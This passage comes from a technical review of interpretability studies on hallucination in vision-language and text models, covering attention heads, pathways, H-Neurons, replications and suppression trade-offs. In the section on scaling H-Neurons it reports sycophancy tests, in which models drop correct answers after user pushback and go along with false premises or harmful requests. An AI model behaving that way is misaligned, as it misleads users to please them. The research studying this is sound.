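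What the model attends to may matter more than how much it attends. In one kitchen picture, a model wrote "microwave" while attending to an area that the logit lens decoded as "vent". In a bedroom picture, it wrote "chair" while attending to an area decoded as "lamp". The model had attended to real objects whose visual tokens were readable, so the errors must have arisen in what it took from those tokens or in what it did afterwards.

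### Heads that copy a false prompt

Some errors start with a false premise in the user's request. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, showed models pictures whose objects they could count correctly, then asked them to describe one to five more objects than were there, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three. When the picture had two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but with more than four they increasingly gave the false one, in up to 80 or 90 percent of cases. In a test with larger errors, a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

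The models were also less confident in their own counts for larger groups, even though those counts were correct. Copying may therefore override the visual evidence mainly where that evidence is weak.

To find the heads involved, the researchers replaced each head's output with an average value, which removes the head's information about the current input but keeps its output at a normal size. They ranked heads by how often this changed the answer from the false number to the true one, then removed the top few together. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

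| Model | Heads removed | Repeats the false number | With random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6% → 1.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5% → 3.2% | 54.6% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1% → 10.2% | 58.3% |

This is the clearest result for any small set of units in this literature, because the effect is large and the random heads come from the same layers. The models also gave the true number in 71 to 78 percent of cases, up from 31 to 46 percent, so they did not simply stop mentioning numbers. Their accuracy on ordinary counting questions stayed about the same or improved. Removing the same heads also made the models less likely to accept a false colour, such as a purple banana, although Janus-Pro still accepted false colours 45 percent of the time.

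Many of these heads are in the very first layer, before the language model has done much to combine text with image. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which are built on the same language model, share their top two heads and half of their top ten. This suggests that the copying originates in the language model rather than the visual parts.

However, the heads have little to do with ordinary object hallucination. On POPE, removing them left LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy at 89.3 percent and raised the other two models' accuracy by one point. A question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" mentions a dog without asserting that there is one, so there is no false claim to copy. Rudman and colleagues tested only attention heads, reasoning that feed-forward layers are more associated with stored knowledge, so their results can't show that attention matters more than feed-forward layers for this error.

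### Heads that bring in prior knowledge

The heads most relevant to language priors come from the experiment in which Lietzow and colleagues asked about the pictured or the usual colour of a blue strawberry. For each picture, the researchers copied one head's output from the run with one question into the run with the other, always at the last position. If $\Delta$ is the lead of "red" over "blue", the head's score is

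$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}.$$

Suppose "red" trails by 2 in the run that receives the copy and leads by 3 in the run that supplies it. If the copy reduces the deficit to 1, the score is $(-1+2)/(3+2) = 0.2$. A score of 1 would mean that this head alone accounted for the whole difference.

Most heads scored close to zero. Between 2.5 and 4.8 percent stood out, including some that worked against the switch. Those that promoted it made up 1.6 to 3.8 percent of all heads. Zeroing all the promoting heads changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers based on prior knowledge and 0.8 to 7.5 percent of those based on the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the picture by default and rely on a few heads to answer from prior knowledge instead.

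The selection method may explain part of that asymmetry. The picture was the same in both runs and only the question differed, so a head that passed on the word "usually" would score well even if it carried no information about strawberries. When the researchers kept the question fixed and changed the picture, they found a partly different set of heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, zeroing this set changed 40.6 percent of the picture-based answers and only 1.4 percent of the knowledge-based ones, the reverse of the original pattern. Results varied in the other models, and in both PaliGemma models zeroing the new set still changed a larger share of the knowledge-based answers.

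Some of the heads seem to carry the answer itself. In every model, the outputs of a few late heads differed between the two questions in a direction corresponding to the pictured colour. Most of the others had no such direct link to a colour word, and Lietzow and colleagues think these heads control which information moves forward.

These results conflict with the idea that priors come mainly from feed-forward layers. In LLaVA-NeXT and both PaliGemma models, no feed-forward layer qualified as promoting the switch. But the experiment covered only the last position, so the prior could still be stored in feed-forward layers. One of these layers could have supplied "red" earlier, at the word "strawberry", and attention heads could then have copied it to the end of the question.

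The tasks also differ. The colour task involves retrieving one known fact on request, whereas in object hallucination nobody has asked for the prior, which may be only a weak association, such as the one between dining tables and forks. So the colour results don't refute Guo and colleagues' claim about object hallucination, but they make it less plausible as a general account of where priors enter an answer.

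### From single components to pathways

Liu and colleagues looked for a still larger unit. Their noise-and-restore experiment measures the lead of the right answer over the wrong one, $\Delta$, with the intact image, with the noisy one, and with the noisy one after restoring a single sublayer. The noise has three times the visual tokens' own standard deviation, enough to bring accuracy down to about chance. The indirect effect of the restored sublayer, and the total effect of the image, are

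$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \mathrm{TE} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}.$$

Suppose the correct answer is "no", and it leads by 4 with the intact image but trails by 1 with the noisy one. If restoring a feed-forward layer makes "no" lead by 0.5, the layer's indirect effect is 1.5, which is 30 percent of the total effect of 5.

They then compared each component's indirect effects on correct answers with those on hallucinated ones. Cohen's $d$ expresses the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. For example, a component with an average effect of 0.30 on correct answers and 0.15 on hallucinated ones, with a standard deviation of 0.30, has a $d$ of 0.5. Liu and colleagues kept components with a statistically significant difference and a $d$ above 0.3 or below −0.3. Those with a positive $d$ form the visual grounding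 pathway, and those with a negative $d$ form the hallucination pathway. Each of the five models had between 26 and 48 such components.

This supports explanations based on units wider than the neuron, but it doesn't favour attention. Of the 15 strongest grounding components (three from each model), 13 are feed-forward layers, as are 8 of the 15 strongest hallucination components.

In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the three strongest grounding components are feed-forward layers 17, 18 and 20, which all fall within the band that Guo and colleagues blame for language priors in LLaVA-1.5. The two models are built on different language models, so the matching layer numbers may be a coincidence. But the measurements are compatible, since both groups found a push towards the right answer that reverses when the model is wrong. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign of language priors, while Liu and colleagues attributed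 it to visual grounding.

### The polarity flip

The grounding components reverse on hallucinated answers. Liu and colleagues call this a polarity flip, and it is their main evidence that language priors have taken over the visual representations.

Most of the flip follows from the method, because the run with the intact image gives the wrong answer on a hallucinated question. Suppose "yes" leads by 2 in that run, so that $\Delta_{\text{clean}} = -2$, and the two answers are tied in the noisy run. Restoring every component would then move $\Delta$ from 0 to −2, and restoring any component that carries a good part of the image's effect will tend to move $\Delta$ in the same direction.

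The way the components were selected probably strengthens the pattern. Components entered the grounding pathway because their effect was larger on correct answers than on hallucinated ones, so a smaller effect on hallucinated answers was partly guaranteed.

The flip was not quite inevitable, because it depends on the result with the noisy image. If a language prior already strongly favoured "dog", "yes" might lead "no" by 3 with the noisy image and by 2 with the intact one. Restoring visual information would then move the model towards the right answer, even though it still got the question wrong. The negative averages suggest instead that the image usually encouraged the hallucination, which fits poorly with the idea that language priors override the image.

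A fairer test would compare each component's share of the total effect. If a layer carried 30 percent of the image's influence both when the model answered correctly and when it hallucinated, the layer would have the same role in both cases, and only the content it carried would differ.

On hallucinated answers, restoring one of the hallucination pathway's components moved four of the five models slightly towards the truth on average, by 0.01 to 0.22. On correct answers, it moved all five away from the truth. This is a problem for the claim that the pathway produces hallucinations, because such a pathway should move a model away from the truth when it hallucinates.

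### Turning down the hallucination pathway

Suppression is a better test of the pathway because it doesn't depend on noisy images. Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the hallucination components by 0.25 or 0.5. They report that this reduced hallucinations by 40 to 76 percent and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

The hallucination rate covers only questions about absent objects, while accuracy covers all questions, so together they show how many errors of each kind the models made. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

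| Model | Components scaled | Fewer hallucinations | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | all 12 | 52% | 21 → 10 | 38 → 54 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | top 10 of 30 | 40% | 10 → 6 | 36 → 40 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | all 20 | 76% | 46 → 11 | 30 → 66 |
| InternVL3-8B | all 6 | 64% | 39 → 14 | 19 → 54 |
| InternVL3-14B | all 16 | 42% | 31 → 18 | 17 → 31 |

In every model, the intervention added at least as many misses as it removed hallucinations. In total, the five models affirmed 88 fewer absent objects and denied 105 more present ones. The intervention made them answer "no" more often without making them better at telling present objects from absent ones. A stricter cut-off on the probability of "yes" would have a similar effect, so the results don't show that the pathway is specific to hallucination.

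The counts for LLaVA and InternVL3-14B assume 400 test questions, half about absent objects, and the counts for the other models assume 500. Liu and colleagues describe all the results as coming from 400 questions, separate from the 100 they used to choose the settings. But Llama's accuracy after suppression (84.6 percent) and InternVL3-8B's accuracy before it (88.4 percent) don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 400. Both do out of 500, so some of these results may include the questions used to choose the settings.

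The drop in LLaVA's hallucination rate from 5.0 to 3.0 percent is a difference of four answers out of about 200. Even if suppression fixed four hallucinations and caused none, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. Scaling only the top three or top five components raised the rate to 6.5 percent, about 13 answers, although those components should be the most closely tied to hallucination. Scaling all 30 lowered the rate to 1.5 percent but reduced accuracy by 9 points, because the model then missed about 79 of the 200 real objects.

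The random control shows that whether the hallucination rate rises or falls depends on which components are scaled. Scaling the same number of random components raised the rate by 0.7 to 7.2 points in the three models tested. The control was not run on LLaVA, which had the weakest result.

Liu and colleagues also point out that suppressing the hallucination pathway did little harm, whereas performance fell to chance when they zeroed the grounding pathway. The comparison is uneven because they removed the grounding pathway entirely but only weakened the hallucination pathway. When they instead halved the grounding pathway's output, on the 100 tuning questions, InternVL3-14B's hallucination rate fell from 20 to 8 percent and its accuracy rose from 87 to 89 percent. That is a drop from ten hallucinations to four, too few to prove much, but moderately suppressing the supposedly helpful pathway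 can evidently appear to reduce hallucination too.

### Choosing neurons through heads

Explanations based on larger units, such as attention heads, can still include neurons. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, argue that ranking each neuron in isolation is a mistake. Their method, HONES, first finds the attention heads that matter for a task, then looks for neurons whose contribution depends on those heads.

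To find the heads, it replaces each one's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measures how far performance on the task falls. It keeps the top 30 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each neuron, it then takes the vector that the neuron adds to the running state, $a_i m_i$, and measures how well this matches the output layer's vector $u_y$ for the correct answer:

$$c_i = (a_i m_i) \cdot u_y.$$

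It repeats the measurement with each important head $h$ disabled. The neuron's final score is the average fall in its contribution, counting increases as zero and giving more weight to more important heads:

$$I_i = \sum_h w_h \, \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; c_i - c_i^{(h)}\right)\right].$$

Suppose a neuron contributes 0.8 to the answer "dog" but only 0.2 when one head is disabled. That head adds 0.6 times its weight to the neuron's score. A neuron that contributes 0.8 regardless of which heads are disabled gets a score of zero, however active it is. A neuron that promoted the same expected object for every image could therefore get a low score, even though it would be a good candidate for a language prior.

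The researchers tested the ranking by silencing the top 1 percent of neurons, about 3,500 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the resulting loss of performance as a percentage of the original score.

| Neurons silenced | Visual questions | Reading text | Captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen through important heads | 27.3 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 7.4 |
| Chosen through random heads | 9.7 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
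| Chosen without heads | 10.2 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Random neurons | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The important heads help identify important neurons, but they aren't indispensable. A gradient-based method that doesn't use them found neurons whose removal reduced performance on visual questions by 20.8 percent, not far below the 27.3 percent for neurons found using the heads.

None of the four tasks measures object hallucination. Captions are scored with BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words shared with human captions. It would penalise an invented fork no more than an accurate but unusual phrase. Some of the visual questions may be about whether an object is present, but their overall accuracy doesn't separate invented objects from other mistakes. HONES has therefore shown that heads help to find neurons that are important for task performance, but not that they help to find neurons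 that cause hallucination.

Wang and colleagues silenced two groups of neurons in LLaVA-1.5 and used the logit lens to see which words lost support. Neurons important only for visual questions had mainly supported generic answers, which the researchers describe as coarse priors, while neurons important for both visual questions and retrieval had supported more specific words that matched the image. If the first group also raises the probability of absent objects, it could contain the feed-forward prior neurons that earlier studies have not isolated. Silencing each group and scoring the captions with CHAIR and recall would test this directly.

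## Do the neurons cause hallucination or only predict it?

Researchers make three separate claims about a group of neurons and hallucination: the group's activity predicts when the model will hallucinate, changing that activity makes hallucination more or less common, and no other group would do as well. A group that predicts hallucination well may have no effect on the output, and a group that does affect the output may have many equivalents elsewhere in the network.

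A neuron that responds to obscure subjects would predict wrong answers without causing them, because models make more mistakes about obscure subjects. Silencing it would not supply the missing facts. Similarly, a neuron in a vision-language model that responds to blur or clutter could predict invented objects without causing them.

The most thorough tests of the three claims use text-only questions, so they apply to image models only by analogy. A model that gets a trivia question wrong usually lacks a fact, whereas a model that reports a fork that isn't in the picture already has the relevant information in its input.

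### How H-Neurons are selected

Gao and colleagues introduced the best-known candidates, which they call H-Neurons, in December 2025. They asked six language models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, which excluded lucky guesses and slips. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that contained the answer.

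For every neuron they measured its share of its layer's output. In the notation used for the feed-forward layer above, the share is

$$q_i = \frac{|a_i|\,\lVert m_i \rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{FFN}(x) \rVert}.$$

If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.2 and the whole layer's output has length 10, the neuron's share is 0.02. The share doesn't depend on the vector's direction, so a neuron that pushes the model towards the right answer can score as high as one that pushes it away.

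The shares, averaged over the marked words, are the inputs $q_i$ to a logistic regression that estimates the probability of a hallucination as $\sigma(\sum_i \theta_i q_i)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it to flag only the answer words of wrong responses, using right answers and all the surrounding words as counterexamples. A penalty of $\lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$ sets most of the weights $\theta_i$ to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons, which make up less than 0.1 percent of the neurons in each model.

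Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty to maximise the sum of two scores, one for how well the classifier detected hallucinations and one for how well the model answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. Their selection therefore already favours neurons whose suppression does not make the model's answers worse.

The percentages below show how often classifiers were right about new answers in two of the six models.

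| Model | Neurons used | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (general) | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | random | 65.2 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | H-Neurons | 83.6 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 56.1 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | H-Neurons | 70.1 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 43.1 |

The claim that H-Neurons predict hallucination is well supported for text, because they did so better than randomly chosen neurons on every set of real questions in all six models. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, such as the manufacturer of a medicine called "volor pri octacap", where its H-Neurons did worse than both random neurons and chance.

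Llama's set is tiny, about nine neurons out of nearly 459,000. Its size can't fully explain the failure, because a similarly sparse set in Llama-3.3-70B was right 96.7 percent of the time on the same kind of question. The failure weakens the case for applying H-Neurons to images. An invented medicine is probably the closest of these tests to an absent object, since in both cases the model should reject the premise.

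### Scaling them changes compliance

Gao and colleagues tested for a causal role by multiplying the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured the effect on over-compliance, a tendency to go along with a request at the expense of truth or safety. They did not report how the scaling changed the number of wrong trivia answers.

One test used questions with false premises, such as a question about a cat's feathers, and counted how often the model accepted the premise. Another measured sycophancy by counting how often the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one after the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Two more tests covered misleading information in the prompt and harmful requests.

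Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests, though not always steadily. In Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy rose and then fell. On average, compliance rose faster in the three smaller models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general disposition to give users what they ask for, and that a wrong answer to a trivia question is one result.

If that is right, H-Neurons should matter most in image tasks where the user asserts something false, as in the questions that call a newspaper a magazine. They should matter less in ordinary captioning, where the prompt doesn't ask for a particular object.

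Gao and colleagues compared H-Neurons with random neurons for prediction, but they describe no such comparison for scaling, so it is unclear how much of the scaling effect is specific to H-Neurons. They also acknowledge that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination effectively.

### Two replications

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026) repeated the selection in five models on six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Classifiers averaged 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others.

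Some of that drop may come from the tasks. Outside general knowledge, the model mostly had to choose among fixed options, such as whether a piece of code was vulnerable, and "hallucination" meant choosing wrongly. If a model calls too much code vulnerable, neurons that favour the word "vulnerable" would predict its errors on code but be useless for law. They could even be misleading in other domains. In one model, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, far below chance.

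The study then scaled the neurons' activations in three models, with 200 new questions per subject. Zeroing them raised the hallucination rate by 0.0019 ($p = 0.316$), or about seven answers in 3,600 if the researchers tested every subject in every model. Tripling them had no larger effect, and scaling random neurons had virtually none. The paper concludes that H-Neurons are reliable markers of hallucination but cannot be used to control it.

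*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, from September 2026, seems to disagree. It selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and reports a causal effect beyond that of random neurons from the same layers. These are its accuracy figures, in percent:

| Model and questions | No change | H-Neurons zeroed | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
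| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. In Gemma, zeroing H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4, so only one point of the drop could be due to which neurons were selected. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as intervening on H-Neurons, but in the opposite direction. The significance tests compare zeroing with no change, so they don't show that H-Neurons have a different effect from random ones.

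The direction of the effect is a bigger problem. If these neurons produced hallucinations, zeroing them should have improved the answers. Instead, both zeroing and doubling them made the answers slightly worse. They look more like a useful part of the network that works best unchanged.

The results of the two replications therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that H-Neurons predict wrong answers, but neither found that silencing them makes wrong answers less common.

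### Five checks on uniqueness

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* is more persuasive on whether other neurons could serve in place of the selected ones. It proposes five diagnostics, each with a rule of thumb for when to worry. Two of them repeat the selection and measure the overlap between sets, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of ten neurons that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33.

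| Diagnostic | Reason to worry | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate each selected neuron with all unselected ones | Over 30% have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons do |
| Repeat the selection on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Rank neurons with a penalty that does not force sparsity | Under half of the selected neurons rank near the top | 0 to 25% do |
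| Intervene on random neurons from the same layers | Similar effect | 1.4 points against 2.4 |
| Repeat the selection on other datasets and models | Almost no shared neurons | Four, one or none shared between datasets |

The way sparse regression assigns weights to neurons that are active together explains the first three results. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always have the same share $q$. The classifier's score then depends only on the sum of their weights, because $\theta_1 q + \theta_2 q = (\theta_1 + \theta_2)q$. If the best sum is 1, the regression could put all the weight on either neuron or give each a weight of 1/2.

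The sparse penalty, $\lambda(|\theta_1| + |\theta_2|)$, is $\lambda$ in every case, so it doesn't favor one split over another. A squared penalty, $\lambda(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, is $\lambda$ when one neuron has all the weight and $\lambda/2$ when the two share it equally, so it spreads the weight across both.

Real neurons never match exactly, and with a sparse penalty a trivial difference determines which one the regression selects. If neuron 1's shares are 10 percent larger than neuron 2's but otherwise identical, a weight of 0.91 on neuron 1 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on neuron 2. The penalty is 9 percent lower with neuron 1 alone, so the regression gives neuron 2 a weight of zero. Another sample of questions may by chance favour neuron 2, and the regression would then select it instead, changing the published list of H-Neurons even though the model is the same.

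A neuron can therefore be related to hallucination and still have a weight of zero, because a near-duplicate may have been slightly more useful and received the weight instead.

The correlation figure would be more informative with a baseline. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, and the paper does not report what share of randomly chosen neurons also have a partner with a correlation above 0.7. If most do, then 19 out of 22 is unremarkable. The resampling and ranking results don't have this weakness, and they support the same conclusion.

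The selection isn't arbitrary either. The sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, which would almost never happen by chance among 348,160. One neuron in layer 16 appears in both of these sets and in MedGemma's. Silencing that neuron alone would be an obvious test, but the study did not include it.

A failed intervention is also harder to interpret when neurons are correlated. As with the absence-aware neurons, zeroing neuron 1 may do little because a copy stays active. But neurons that are active together don't necessarily have the same effect, because each adds its own vector $m_i$ to the running state. Neuron 2 can predict hallucination just as well as neuron 1 without being able to replace it in the computation. Only an intervention on the whole group could show whether a copy was masking neuron 1's effect, and neither replication ran one.

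### Random neurons predict well too

If the information is spread over many neurons, a large enough random sample should pick it up. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) tested this in three text models and measured neuron activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. With several thousand neurons, random sets did slightly better than selected ones in all three models. In Mistral-7B, for example, the AUROC was 0.829 for random sets and 0.825 for selected ones.

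On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat random ones from the same layers at every set size from 4 to 256, and their advantage was largest for small sets. On another set of questions, about common misconceptions, they had no advantage in one of the three models. A short list of neurons can therefore efficiently summarize information that many others also carry. Derogar Odolou and colleagues did not intervene on any neurons, and they say their results establish nothing about causes.

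Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found much the same with medical questions in four models. Selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than 50, and from about 300 neurons random sets did as well. But the neurons may have partly detected which dataset a question came from. Meditron-7B, one of the four models, was wrong on 74 percent of the questions in one dataset and 5 percent of those in another. The published counts imply that a classifier using only the source dataset would have an AUROC of 0.77 on the pooled questions, compared with 0.80 for the classifier that used the neurons. Random neurons could easily pick up such a large difference between datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 0.67 against 0.86, so that model's neurons must carry information beyond the source of the question.

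Vankadaru and colleagues also tested the effect of changing neurons. Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 comparisons, one for each model and dataset, was significant after correction for multiple tests, although some datasets contained too few errors for a fair test. The September replication left out this comparison, which gives little sign that the selected neurons affect the output more than random ones do. The interventions were limited to one layer, so they don't show what changing neurons across many layers would do.

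### A method built for correlated neurons

One study of a text-only model did find that silencing selected neurons reduced errors. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B list academic references from memory and checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier. They then looked for neurons that predicted errors in each field.

Their regression combines the two penalties:

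$$\alpha \Big[\, r \sum_i |\theta_i| + \frac{1-r}{2} \sum_i \theta_i^2 \Big], \qquad r = 0.8.$$

The penalty for putting all the weight on one of the two identical neurons above is $0.9\alpha$, and the penalty for splitting it evenly is $0.85\alpha$, so the regression now tends to keep both. Chen and colleagues repeated the regression on 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons selected in more than 60 percent of the runs. For titles, this left 224 of about 1.77 million neurons.

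Zeroing those 224 neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3 to 82.8 percent, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 59.9 percent. This appears to be the best evidence that silencing a small set of neurons can prevent a kind of hallucination.

The random result is suspicious, however, because removing 224 random neurons out of 1.77 million should do almost nothing, as it did in the April replication and in the LLaVA-1.5 study of absence-aware neurons. The score probably dropped 16 points because any small disturbance leads the model to list different references, some easier to remember than others. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so an improvement of 6.5 points could have the same cause.

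The results for the other fields are inconclusive. Zeroing the author neurons raised accuracy on authors by 6.2 points, but zeroing the venue neurons lowered accuracy on venues by 6.1. Across all five fields, the comparison with random neurons gives $p = 0.062$. Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced correct titles to 4.7 percent, but it also reduced correct authors to zero, which looks like a general breakdown. Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

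### Whether the outcome measures explain the disagreement

Gao and colleagues measured compliance, while the replications measured wrong answers. The April paper suggests that this may be why the results differ, and the details of the tests make that plausible.

If H-Neurons make a model more willing to answer when it should decline, the effect would show on questions with a false premise, where declining is the right response. It would not show on multiple-choice questions, because the model has to pick an option anyway and would pick the same one if it were less willing to answer. Five of the six subjects in the April study had questions of roughly this kind.

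The September study used open questions, but it counted refusals as incorrect. If zeroing H-Neurons led Gemma to say "I don't know" where it had previously invented an answer, its accuracy would stay the same even though it hallucinated less. If it also declined a few questions that it had been getting right, its accuracy would fall, as it did. Neither study reports refusals separately, so this explanation is a guess.

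The studies also selected neurons differently. In Gemma 3 4B, Gao and colleagues selected about 35 neurons, while the September study selected nine. Gao and colleagues also adjusted their set based on its effect under suppression, whereas both replications selected neurons for prediction alone. The April study also did not divide a neuron's contribution by the layer's output, which can favour neurons in layers with large outputs. These differences could matter more for interventions than for prediction.

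So the results are compatible, because H-Neurons could affect whether a model complies with a request without much affecting whether it can answer correctly. But nobody has measured both outcomes after the same intervention on the same neurons. The evidence that H-Neurons affect compliance also lacks a control, because nobody has repeated the compliance tests with random neurons.

### Evidence from image models

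A brief literature search found no direct test of H-Neurons on images, though one may exist. Such a test would not be hard to run, because Gemma 3 4B, which both Gao and colleagues and the September study examined, also accepts images. A researcher could take the neurons selected on trivia questions and check whether they are more active when the model names an object that is not in the image.

There is some reason to expect a connection in other image models too. Gao and colleagues found that classifiers trained on their six models still worked on the versions from before instruction tuning, and that the tuning changed the H-Neurons' weights relatively little. Vision-language models like LLaVA start from a trained language model, so the same neurons might also survive their further training.

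The available evidence from images is mostly about prediction. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, looked at which units are active together instead of how active each one is. Their units are coordinates of the running state between blocks, although they call them neurons. For each input, they took a unit's activations over all the image and text tokens, $H_i$, and calculated its correlation with every other unit in the layer:

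$$W_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}(H_i, H_j).$$

In the resulting graph, strongly correlated units have strong links. A small neural network then predicted from the pattern of links alone whether the input contained a hallucination. Each input combined a question about an image with an answer, and half the answers were faithful and half hallucinated.

| Model | Accuracy from correlations | Accuracy from averaged word vectors |
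|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 78.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.8% | 64.9% |

The correlations clearly carry information about hallucination, which fits the view that the signal is spread over many units. The figures are somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues report the best result on the test questions over the course of training. An average of word vectors is also a weak baseline. It ignores word order and most of the meaning, so it doesn't show how much the model could infer from the text alone. Running the same procedure without the image would measure that.

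The dataset also supplied the answers, so the detector had to identify false text containing errors that the model under study may never have made itself. The detector may have picked up the kind of signal that the absence-aware neurons carry.

He and colleagues also silenced the best-connected 1 percent of units, which reduced accuracy more than silencing random or highly active ones. But they measured accuracy on recognising sports and colours and counting objects, so the result shows that these units are important in general. Accuracy also fell whether they turned selected units up or down, much as it did with H-Neurons in the September study. These experiments don't test whether the units cause hallucination.

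Causal tests with a random control exist for image models, but not for neurons that promote hallucination. The absence-aware neurons counteract hallucination, and the dual-pathway study scaled whole sublayers rather than individual neurons.

### What a convincing test would include

The selection would have to isolate neurons specific to hallucination, which should be more active for a false "yes" than for either a true "yes" about the same kind of object or a correct "no" about an absent one. Only comparing wrong answers with right ones is not enough, because this could also pick out absence-aware neurons. The model would have to produce the errors itself, on ordinary images, and the researchers would need to intervene on different images from those they used for the selection.

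Researchers would then silence the few neurons that sparse regression picks and, separately, the whole correlated group they come from. If only silencing the whole group works, the effects in the text studies were small because duplicate neurons were left active. The control neurons should come from the same layers as the silenced ones and contribute about as much to the output. Patching would be a useful check on the results of zeroing.

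The main comparison should be between the selected neurons and the controls on the same questions. This takes more data than most of these studies used. If the two interventions lead to different answers on 3 percent of questions and the net difference is one percentage point, a test needs about 2,400 questions about absent objects to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Researchers should report "yes" rates separately for present and absent objects and, for captions, recall and length. Amplifying the neurons should increase hallucination without causing a general breakdown in the model's output. Researchers should also compare the benefit of silencing the neurons with the benefit of requiring a higher probability before the model answers "yes".

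Last, the researchers would test whether the selected neurons are unique. They would set those neurons aside, repeat the search among the remaining ones, and silence the new set. If this reduced hallucination just as much, the original neurons would still be a cause, but there would be no reason to call them "the hallucination neurons".

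## Does suppression cost correct detail?

Suppressing units is meant to remove false objects from a model's output and keep the real ones. Optimists think it roughly does this, because the suppressed units contribute mainly to false objects. Sceptics think it makes the model name fewer objects of any kind in captions and answer "no" more often, whether or not the object is there. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, call this "risk suppression". Hallucination scores improve in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring what the model still gets right.

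### The price in recall

Guo and colleagues compared FADE, which shrinks the output of one feed-forward layer, with several other methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two of these also reduced hallucination in captions: PAI, which strengthens attention to the image, and VISTA, which adds precomputed vectors to the model's internal states. Neither suppresses individual units, but their results show how much correct detail is lost when hallucination is reduced more strongly.

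| Method | CHAIR-S | Recall | Caption length | Recall lost per point of CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 80.6 | 101.2 | |
| FADE | 46.6 | 78.7 | 98.6 | 0.59 |
| PAI | 35.6 | 74.8 | 107.6 | 0.41 |
| VISTA | 19.2 | 62.6 | 86.2 | 0.59 |

The last column is the fall in recall divided by the fall in CHAIR-S. For FADE the ratio is $(80.6 - 78.7)/(49.8 - 46.6) = 1.9/3.2 \approx 0.59$, the same as for VISTA. FADE loses much less recall than VISTA largely because it removes far fewer hallucinations.

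The rate for FADE is imprecise. With 500 captions, 3.2 points is a net change of 16 captions. If the net change had been 12 or 20 captions, the rate would have been 0.79 or 0.48.

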